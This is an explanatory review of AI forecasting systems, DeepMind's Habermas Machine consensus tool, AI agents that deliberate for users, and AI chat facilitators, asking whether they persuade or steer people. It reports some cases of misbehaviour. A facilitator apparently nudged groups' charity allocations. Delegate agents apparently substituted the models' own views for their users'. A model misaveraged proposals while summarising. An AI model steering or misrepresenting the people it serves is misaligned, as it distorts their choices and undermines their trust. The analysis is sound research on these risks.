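The system breaks a question into smaller ones and uses them to search the news. For an election, it might look up campaign finances and the state of the economy as well as polls. GPT-3.5 discards irrelevant articles and summarises the others, and the 15 most relevant summaries go to GPT-4. GPT-4 restates the question, writes arguments for and against the event happening, weighs them, and makes an estimate. The prompt also includes instructions to check for overconfidence and consider how often similar events have happened.

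The system makes six forecasts. Three come from different versions of the prompt, and three come from a copy of GPT-4 that the team fine-tuned on reasoning that had led to better forecasts than the crowd's. The system then combines all six in a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of outliers.

On 914 questions, Halawi and colleagues' forecasting system scored 0.179 and the crowd scored 0.149, where lower is better. The system scored 0.186 without the fine-tuned model and 0.206 without either that model or the news search, so searching contributed more than fine-tuning. The system also rarely gave probabilities near zero, even when the crowd did. Halawi and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training made it hedge.

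### Training on what happened

The most direct way to train a forecaster is to use the Brier score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, using a model with 14 billion parameters. They collected 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and generated another 100,000 automatically. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date, gave a probability, and received the negative of its Brier score as its reward. It saw the questions in chronological order and each one only once, because a model that sees a question again can memorise the outcome.

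The team then tested it on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error in this table is the average gap between forecast probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The same model after training, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
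| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

A fairly small model was trained on outcomes, without anyone having to approve of its answers. It became more accurate than o1, then one of the best models available, but was still well behind the market.

The details of the training mattered, however, because one standard method can push a model towards false certainty. The model answers the same question several times, and the method subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the model answers 0% once and 10% once. In nine cases out of ten, the event doesn't happen, and 0% earns 0.01 more than 10%. In the tenth case, it earns 0.19 less. Over ten such questions, the original rewards therefore favour 10%, the accurate answer. But dividing by the standard deviation makes all these gaps the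 same size, so training favours 0%, which earns more in nine cases out of ten.

With this method and no other safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. It gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, though some answers then switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish.

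To prevent this, they added penalties for nonsense and for failing to explain the answer. The reward could also include a bonus for the quality of the explanation, as judged by an automatic scorer. If the scorer gives high marks to explanations that merely sound convincing, this bonus restores some of the incentive that training on outcomes was supposed to remove.

More recent work also trains models to do the research behind a forecast. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the same reward for models that choose their own searches, and trains them on live questions as the answers become known. *AlphaBet* (2026) has a model research the same event at several dates and uses the outcome to train the model's decisions at each date.

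### How good the best systems are

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also scored slightly better than the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events.

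The human baseline in this comparison is weak. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with today's systems. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

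Systems can also borrow human judgement by copying the market prices that ForecastBench gives them. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reports in *The Copier Line* that as of 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten those prices. This isn't evidence that people forecast better than AI systems, but it does mean a good score on market questions may owe a lot to the people who set the prices.

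On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The four-month contest had hundreds of entrants, and its questions included whether oil would reach certain prices and whether an American state would restrict data centres. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

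The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that the models would pass them by mid-2027. The cup results are therefore good evidence that cheap AI systems can beat most human entrants over a few months, but weaker evidence that they can beat the best forecasters.

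### Forecasting with an assistant

An accurate model could still make its users' forecasts worse if they misunderstand it or trust it at the wrong times. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on users in an experiment with 991 people. In November 2023, participants forecast six numbers for the end of the year, such as a stock index and the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean.

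Some participants had a GPT-4 Turbo assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts, so the experiment doesn't compare using AI with using none.

The biased assistant's own forecasts were worse than the good assistant's on all six questions. For example, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one. Yet the two assistants seemed to help people about equally. On a scale that adjusts for the difficulty of each question, the average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the biased one. The difference between the assistants could be due to chance.

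One question distorted these results. It asked about the Bitcoin network's computing power, and some people apparently gave the price of a bitcoin instead. The biased assistant led people to enter much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Schoenegger and colleagues repeated the analysis without this question, a step they hadn't planned in advance:

| Group | Average individual error | Error of the group's median forecast |
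|---|---|---|
| Good assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Control | 0.67 | 0.15 |

In this analysis, the biased assistant reduced individual errors by 29% but almost doubled the error of the group as a whole. One likely explanation is that it prevented some wild guesses while pulling everyone toward its own forecasts, which were too high on every question. Guesses that are far too high or far too low tend to cancel out in a group's median, but a shared bias doesn't. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the same concern about many people privately consulting one model.

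A tool can therefore improve most people's forecasts and still distort what they expect as a group. Users who compared their results with their earlier ones would see an improvement and might reasonably trust the assistant more. The researchers gave the biased assistant bad habits but didn't design it to promote a particular view, so the experiment doesn't show how far a deliberately misleading assistant could sway people.

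An operator with an agenda could make much smaller changes. Moving an accurate forecast by 5 percentage points worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.05², or 0.0025. Even with 1,265 questions, the 95% interval around Turtel and colleagues' result extended about 0.0125 on either side. A small bias in forecasts about one political party would easily go unnoticed in a public accuracy score. Checking calibration on that topic alone could reveal the bias, but would probably require several hundred resolved questions.

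### Reasons and long horizons

Accurate probabilities are often hard to use. The newsletter article *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, argues that decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would change its chances. An official who learns that a new bus network has a 40% chance of meeting its passenger target still doesn't know whether to cut fares or add routes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that politicians are hard to convince with forecasts. Hindustan Times notes that AI forecasters can explain their reasoning, which helps persuade decision-makers to take them seriously.

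Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system made by the company FutureSearch whether a new project would halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. After about five minutes, the system gave a 7% chance. It wrote that "the biology is brutal" because more than 200 viruses cause colds, and argued that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness.

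Developers can eventually score the 7% against the outcome, but the outcome can't show whether these reasons were good. A model could support an accurate probability with false or one-sided claims without affecting its Brier score. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that training on single outcomes can even produce reasoning that rationalises the result. Developers could turn some reasons into separate forecasts, such as whether a vaccine will enter a large trial by 2029, and score those too. That wouldn't work for a claim about why past vaccines failed.

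The 2040 question also resolves far too late to train any model in use today. Developers can train on questions that resolve sooner and hope the skill carries over, or use human feedback, as Forethought expected in its earlier essay. Forethought also suggests training models only on text from before a certain date. A model whose training text ended in 2000 could make 25-year forecasts that researchers could score immediately.

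Many policy questions never resolve. If a city asks how a congestion charge would affect traffic and then decides against one, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Even when the condition comes true, the outcome may not reveal what caused it. For example, a bad economy could help the opposition win an election and then persist, making the new government look responsible. The institute is testing forecasts of cause and effect in Freeciv, a strategy game where researchers can reload a saved game and change one decision.

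A forecast can also change the outcome. If a widely trusted system gave a bank a 60% chance of failing, customers might withdraw their money and make it fail. Training on outcomes would then reward the system for a prediction that came true partly because people believed it. Forethought doesn't expect this to matter until people trust AI forecasters very much.

### The general models underneath

Training on outcomes gives developers a better goal than approval, but forecasting aids still seem to need many of the skills that make a chatbot persuasive. Most leading systems are frontier chatbots inside a program that guides them through research. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind these specialised systems, and *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) suggests that general ability may matter most for accuracy. Halawi and colleagues' system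 had to find relevant facts and write arguments for both sides, which a persuasive chatbot also needs to do.

Specialised training can replace some of this general ability. Turtel and colleagues' small model beat o1, and when Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, their system's score worsened only from 0.179 to 0.182. But the small model began as a general language model, and Halawi and colleagues' system still used GPT-4 for half of its forecasts. These results suggest that funders could improve forecasting without paying for ever larger models, though they would probably still need a general model.

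It is unclear whether training on outcomes also makes a model more persuasive. Turtel and colleagues measured accuracy, calibration and profits in simulated trading, and a brief search found no study that tested persuasion before and after this kind of training. The training might help a model choose stronger arguments by teaching it which evidence matters. It might also make the model less persuasive by teaching it to say "about 70%" instead of "definitely".

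## Is a consensus statement optimised for endorsement a form of persuasion?

A forecast can eventually be checked against events, but there is no similar test of whether a group has found a good shared position. Google DeepMind therefore trained its consensus-finding tool, the Habermas Machine, on whether people endorsed what it wrote. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

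In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups liked its statements and were less divided after reading them. A good mediator would have these effects, but so might a program that was simply good at getting people to accept things.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Suppose five people are asked whether their city should make buses free. Each has five minutes to write an opinion in private, and they never talk to each other. The system then works like this:

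1. A language model reads the five opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
2. A personalised reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16, based on what that member wrote.
3. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
4. The system repeats this to produce a few winners. The members rank them, and the same rule picks one.
5. Each member writes a private critique of that statement. The system goes through the steps again with the critiques added, and the members choose between the original and revised statements.

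The model that writes the candidate statements is a 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022. The team fine-tuned it on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. The reward model is a 1.4-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It learned from people's rankings just as an ordinary reward model learns from pairs of answers, except that its score also depends on the person's opinion, so the same statement can score high for one member and low for another.

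To see how the vote works, take three candidates:

- Free: "The city should make buses free."
- Routes: "The city should keep fares and pay for extra routes."
- Vague: "The city should have a bus service that works for everyone."

Two members rank them Free, Vague, Routes. Two rank them Routes, Vague, Free. The last member ranks them Vague, Free, Routes. The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs:

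Vague beats Free, 3 to 2

Vague beats Routes, 3 to 2

Free beats Routes, 3 to 2

Vague wins, although only one member liked it best, because each camp prefers it to the other camp's proposal.

Sometimes the results form a cycle. In a group of seven, Free might beat Routes 5 to 2, Routes might beat Vague 5 to 2, and Vague might beat Free 4 to 3. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, counting each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory. The chain from Free through Routes to Vague has five votes at every link, while Vague's direct victory over Free has only four, so Free finishes above Vague. Free also finishes above Routes, because the chain from Routes through Vague back to Free has a strength of only four, so Free wins. DeepMind chose this method partly because near-identical candidates don't split the vote.

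A separate group of 155 raters found the AI-written statements clearer and more informative than statements written by people. But in a 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed them more after the team adjusted for length. None of the mediators were professionals, so this is a modest advantage over amateurs.

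Members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked whichever statement came later, so the team ran another experiment in which 245 people wrote critiques. The machine used the critiques for some of the new statements but not others, and people preferred the statements that used them.

To measure how divided each group was, the team asked people before and after the session whether they agreed with a position, then subtracted the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Across three samples totalling 1,692 people, this score rose by an average of about 8 points. In a group of five with no neutral members, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In one of the samples, the share of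 groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of the machine's statements. Their groups did not become less divided.

The team also estimated how much minority views influenced the statements. They used a program to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then worked out which mix of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement's position. The minority made up 29% of the average divided group, and its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's opinions were at +1 and the minority's at −1, the statement would move from 0.42 to 0.28. Critiques therefore moved the statements towards the minority but left them on the majority's side.

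According to the 2026 follow-up, removing parts of the system to see which mattered showed that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. The small reward model also worked better than a large general-purpose model without special training for the task. A small, narrow model did the most important job, which weakens the claim of shared competence for consensus-finding tools. But that job was predicting what people would approve of, so the finding strengthens the claim of shared target.

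Finally, the team held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Division fell by a similar amount. On five of the questions, views in different groups also tended to shift in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

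### Did the machine persuade them?

Under the broad definition of persuasion, the machine's statements probably did persuade people, because they changed their positions after reading the statements but not after reading each other's opinions. The method also resembles the one Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used to make Llama models more persuasive, except that DeepMind's reward model predicts approval instead of change in belief.

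Neither score measures accuracy. In an example description of the Habermas Machine, *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system does not inform participants, who are assumed to be informed already. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it can't check facts, so ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

People who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the starting positions of others in their group. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement of common ground helped people change their minds. But the result would be the same if skilful wording had won people over, or if agreeable people were more likely both to endorse the statement and to move towards others' views.

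The machine's apparent neutrality may have added to its influence. The outside raters thought its statements were less likely than the human ones to reflect the writer's own opinion. *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (Cohen and Kugelberg, 2025) suggests that people may trust the system because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements.

A persuader normally starts with a conclusion, whereas the Habermas Machine builds its statements from the group's opinions. On a scale from "disagree" to "agree", 96% of its statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions. Among groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A system that pushed everyone towards the majority would have produced a wider gap between the two.

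The members also had real control, since they voted, criticised the winning statement and could reject the revision. In surveys, they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, though this is weak evidence because people can be manipulated without noticing. When a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, the group's views converged in much the same way. The effect may therefore come from reading a good compromise rather than from any special persuasive skill in the AI, although this analysis was not planned in advance.

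The shifts in the citizens' assembly are harder to interpret. People in separate groups might have moved the same way because one side had better arguments, or because the machine's statements favoured one side. The team checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. But the estimate was positive, at 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the test can't rule out some influence. The test also measured only which side a statement leaned towards, so it would miss a balanced statement that made one side's reasons sound better.

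Even if the machine was neutral in these experiments, an operator could choose its conclusion in advance. The operator could tell the writing model to produce only statements in favour of free buses, and the reward model would select the version that opponents minded least. The group's members would then be voting on different wordings of the same conclusion. They could object in their critiques, but the same system would write the revision. None of the paper's seven experiments tested this, so they don't show how many people would notice.

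### Checking what a statement leaves out

A mediator can win agreement by finding something that people share, or by leaving out whatever they would fight about. One way to tell these apart is to show group members what the statement omitted and ask whether they still endorse the statement. If endorsement falls sharply, the omissions helped produce the agreement. Experimenters should do the same with statements written by human mediators, because any short summary leaves things out, and reminding people of the omissions might lower support for any statement.

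The existing experiments can't settle this question. In the main procedure, members wrote their opinions privately and saw the machine's statements but not each other's opinions, so they could notice when a statement left out their own point but not when it left out someone else's.

A later vote on specific proposals would also help. If five people endorse a statement calling for a bus service that works for everyone, then split over fares exactly as before, the statement only hid their disagreement.

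Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes measuring omissions automatically. Members or facilitators would flag important critiques and give each one a weight. A program would then find the clause in the statement that is closest in meaning to each critique and calculate:

erasure = sum of weight × (1 − similarity to the closest clause)

Suppose one critique has a weight of 1 and a similarity of 0.9, and another a weight of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2. The erasure score is 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, and most of it comes from the second, neglected critique. The system would choose statements by predicted endorsement minus a penalty for erasure, plus bonuses for covering the main groups of opinion and minority views.

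Zaghouani has not yet tested this measure. It has the same weakness as programs that match claims to old fact-checks, because a clause that rejected a critique might be similar enough to the critique to count as including it. Zaghouani also suggests removing a person's contribution and regenerating the statement, which would show more directly whether that contribution had any influence.

### Should agreement be the goal?

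Some critics object to consensus as a goal. Volpe argues that a tool that generates consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement and about moral inclusivity. As Zaghouani summarises the argument, Habermas never said that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, and optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by communicating with each other.

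In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández also objects to the procedure as a whole, because people write opinions and rank statements alone, without the arguing that would normally connect these steps. A language model also had some control over the agenda, since it generated the discussion questions from examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández adds that Google benefits if the public sees AI as a help to democracy, because people may then demand less regulation. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025), which he wrote with Oleart, extends the criticism to technological fixes for democracy in general.

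Tessler and colleagues reply that groups often have to agree on a text before they can act together, as in a contract or a peace settlement. They also say that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view, since someone might endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. The 2026 follow-up gives "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as a possible form. They present the statements as proposals for further discussion, not binding decisions, and want to combine the machine with other steps, such as hearing from experts.

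Private mediation may do less than a conversation to build trust and empathy. But it removes the social pressure of speaking in front of others, and it could include people who would never get a seat at an assembly.

These replies show that the machine could describe a disagreement honestly, but it will do so only if such a statement wins the election. In the bus example, a fourth candidate might be "Everyone wants better buses, but the group is split over fares." It would beat Vague only if members preferred an accurate description of their dispute to a pleasant sentence that avoided it. DeepMind's reward model learned from people's rankings, so it would favour honest descriptions of disagreement only as far as people do.

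### What voting theory can guarantee

The choice of voting rule matters too. Suppose the fifth member of the bus group changes sides, so that three people rank the statements Free, Vague, Routes and two rank them Routes, Vague, Free. Free now beats both alternatives 3 to 2 and wins, even though two of the five rank it last.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that the Schulze method is unsuitable for finding common ground because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. DeepMind found that minorities had influence on average, which doesn't guarantee influence for the minority in a particular group. Chooi and colleagues propose choosing a statement from the proportional veto core instead, an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s.

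In this approach, a set of members who make up a share *t* of the group can block a statement if they all prefer more than 1 − *t* of the alternatives to it. The two supporters of Routes are 0.4 of the group, so they need more than 0.6. They prefer two of the three statements (0.67) to Free, so they can block it. The three supporters of Free need more than 0.4, and they can block Routes in the same way. No set of members can block Vague.

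The rule therefore protects the minority from the statement it likes least, but it doesn't guarantee that the selected statement has any substance, and in this example it selects the one with the least content.

A language model can write endless statements, so Chooi and colleagues measure the size of a set of statements by how often the model would produce one of them. Suppose a model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. If members see the neutral summaries as interchangeable, the Schulze method treats them as one candidate, and a slight majority that enjoys the insult can make it win. Under the veto rule, members who prefer the neutral summaries can block the insult if they make up more than 1% of the group.

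Since no one can examine every possible statement, the method allows a small error, *ε*. A set of members can then block a statement only if they prefer more than 1 − *t* + *ε* of the alternatives to it. Chooi and colleagues show that the number of statements the system must sample grows roughly with 1/*ε*², so halving the error requires about four times as many samples. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

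In tests, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a sizeable minority could block. Statements that a language model wrote as compromises usually did well, but the model did worse when the researchers hadn't tuned it to the population. ChatGPT generated both the statements and the preferences in these tests, so the results show little about real groups.

The guarantee also depends on who controls the model. If an operator's model wrote mostly statements in favour of free buses, opponents would have few alternatives to prefer, so they would find it harder to block a statement. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

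Generative social choice, a related approach developed by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, chooses several statements that represent a group's opinions in proportion, instead of a single statement. Roughly, if the system picks five statements, a fifth of the group with similar views can expect one that represents them. This removes much of the pressure to be vague, but the group then has to find common ground in some other way.

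DeepMind's 2022 predecessor to the Habermas Machine, built by Bakker and colleagues, combined predicted strengths of preference instead of rankings. According to Tessler and colleagues, Bakker's team tried several formulas, from weighting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. Adding up strengths assumes that one person's "strongly agree" means the same as another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. Rankings reduce this problem, but people can still misrepresent their opinions to move the statement towards what they want.

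None of these rules can correct a bad prediction. The Habermas Machine uses the reward model's predictions as votes to reduce each set of 16 candidates to one, and Chooi and colleagues report that members then choose among only four winners. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If so, the system could discard statements those people would have liked before they could vote.

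Larger groups would require more such steps. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two more rounds. Residents could inspect the statements from every stage. But a view held by one person at each table, or 100 people in total, might disappear in the first round.

### Sending an AI representative

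The best arguments that the Habermas Machine isn't manipulating people depend on the members themselves writing the opinions, ranking the final candidate statements and criticising the winner. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents write the opinions and rank the statements on people's behalf.

An agent interviews its user and keeps a written record of their views. It then joins discussions on a schedule, choosing topics on which it judges that it has enough information. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the candidate statements, and can add one of its own. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winner. There is no separate round of critiques. Users who disagree can edit anything their agent produced, and the site recalculates the result. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

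The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues scored the opinions in each discussion for similarity in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for those written after an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, were no more varied.

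Giving an agent more information about its user didn't seem to help either. Opinions based on longer records were, if anything, slightly more like the other opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own views were replacing those of the users, though they couldn't isolate the cause. Only 33 of the opinions in the comparison came after a topic interview, and users who complete one may already have more distinctive views.

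When people delegate a discussion to AI agents, there is less opportunity to persuade them during it, because they may not be reading it. But high endorsement then means only that the agents ranked a statement highly, and they may share the same bias. The consensus could reflect what a few language models tend to write about a topic, without any person having changed their mind or agreed to anything.

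Vague statements are also a problem for the site. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a consensus across ten discussions, with language models as judges. No method was best both at representing the agents' opinions and at giving a policymaker something specific enough to act on.

Users can correct their agents, but first they have to notice a mistake. Each week the site emails them the recent action by their agent that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Users therefore rely on another model to show them errors, and that model compares the action only with the agent's own record of what the user thinks.

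## Do AI facilitators steer the groups they help?

The Habermas Machine writes a group's conclusion for its members to vote on. An AI facilitator joins a live discussion, usually as an extra participant in a text chat, and leaves the members to reach their own conclusion. It might sum up what people have said, invite a quiet member to speak, or point out that everyone has agreed without giving reasons. Another design helps each member think through their view in private before the discussion starts.

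*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between process and content interventions. Process interventions organise a discussion, for example by keeping time or collecting points. Content interventions add the facilitator's own information, judgements or recommendations. A facilitator limited to process might improve a discussion without influencing what the group decides, which would be a good example of decoupling. But anyone who sums up a discussion has to choose what to repeat, and that choice could affect the group's decision.

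### Dividing money between charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments at Google DeepMind in which 879 people, in groups of three, helped divide $7,200 among nine charities. Each group held three rounds, with three charities in each. In each round, members divided a budget individually, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then divided it again. The average of their final choices became the group's allocation. Groups that agreed more closely had more weight in the real donations, so members had a reason to compromise.

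The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three models that had only a short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people, used Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout. Every group had one round without a facilitator, one with a summariser, and one with a facilitator that looked for six common problems, such as one member dominating or the group getting stuck between two options. Both the summariser and the facilitator had instructions not to introduce their own ideas.

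| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summariser | Problem-spotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement during the round (scale of 0 to 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

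Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. There was little room to do so, since the median group without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement.

People still clearly preferred having a facilitator, especially those who cared most about how the money was divided. Many of them said the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, although members' contributions were no more equal and people felt no more heard. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". They also write that participants trusted the process more, but none of the survey questions they list is about trust. User preference would therefore be a poor training target here too.

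The most worrying result is the fall in the share given to the Global Fund for Women. With the problem-spotter, that share fell by 5.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 33.3% each charity would get in an even split.

This analysis was exploratory, and the team had not designed the experiment to detect such shifts. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 comparisons, of which about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The reported p-value for the women's charity was below 0.001, which would still be significant after correcting for 18 comparisons. But the test assumes that observations are independent, and members of a group influence each other, so the evidence is weaker than it looks if the test counted the three members separately.

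The analysis also compared final allocations rather than how much people changed their allocations, so groups that happened to start out less keen on the women's charity would look as if a facilitator had steered them. The team recorded everyone's starting allocation, so it could check this.

### How a summary could change the result

Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts and suggest that facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. Suppose three members want to give a charity 30%, 30% and 0%, an average of 20%. The facilitator repeats one member's figure, *r*, and everyone moves a fraction *k* of the way towards it. The new average is:

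20 + *k*(*r* − 20)

If *k* is one third, repeating the 0% proposal lowers the average to 13.3%, and repeating a 30% proposal raises it to 23.3%. Both summaries are accurate, but the choice between them moves the result by ten percentage points. This can happen even if the facilitator has no view about the charity, since it might repeat the most recent proposal or the one that is easiest to state.

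In one group from the first experiment, a member proposed 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for housing orphans. Another proposed 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but was open to changing. The first member then offered to accept that split. Gemini proposed it to the group and kept asking members to confirm it until all three had agreed. Gemini had also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for giving the orphans a small share, so the group may well have reached the same result without Gemini.

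GPT-5 mini, which had not been told to withhold its own ideas, opened one discussion by suggesting three splits, and two members later answered by naming one of them. When averaging the group's proposals, the model also counted one member's 20% for the rainforest as 40%. It therefore proposed 21% for the rainforest, 34% for children and 45% for Sudan, when the correct averages were 14%, 34% and 52%. The discussion ended four seconds later, so the mistake probably did no harm. In this experiment, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote roughly five times as much as the three members combined, so anyone checking their summaries had a lot to read.

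But repetition may not be the main cause of the shift. The women's charity lost more under the problem-spotter, which wrote less than the summariser and mostly asked questions. It most often spoke up because a group had agreed too quickly or without giving reasons. Asking for reasons might disadvantage a charity whose work is harder to describe. A member of one group without a facilitator called the women's charity "too vague". But the experiment didn't test this explanation, and the gap between the two facilitators could be due to chance.

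### When there is a right answer

Some influence on a group's decision is welcome if it helps the group find the right answer. Alsobay and colleagues tested this with 281 groups of five, who had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With each advantage counted as +1 and each drawback as −1, the best city scored 6 across all 30 facts and the runner-up scored 2. But each member saw only some of the facts, and the runner-up looked best on those. Members had to share what they knew for the group to find the best city.

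Some groups had a GPT-4o facilitator, which was given none of the facts. Its job was to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons. These groups mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without a facilitator, a moderate to large effect (*d* = 0.61, where *d* is the difference measured in standard deviations). Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the GPT-4o facilitator, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator and 47% of groups with a human volunteer facilitator.

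Participation therefore became more equal here, though it hadn't in the charity experiment. The groups were larger, the discussions lasted ten minutes, and the model addressed individual members in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some participants found being addressed individually helpful, and others felt singled out. The two experiments also measured participation differently, and a member can send many messages without adding a fact.

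The extra facts didn't lead to better decisions. The best city was chosen by 23% of groups with the AI facilitator and 31% of those without one. This difference could be due to chance. If members had added up the facts they mentioned, the best city would have won in 63% of the AI-facilitated groups. Members seem to have kept giving too much weight to the city that had looked best at the start.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) picked the correct candidate with an AI facilitator that worked at the individual level, and the same number did with one that worked at the group level. Without a facilitator, 32.6% of groups were correct. Either version multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 2.7, although the interval runs from 1.15 to 6.28.

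A change in the outcome is therefore not enough to show steering. On a task with a right answer, a facilitator has to change some decisions to be useful. The concern is that groups may move towards an option for reasons unrelated to its merits. This is much harder to identify when they are choosing between charities, where there is no agreed right answer.

### Reflection before the discussion

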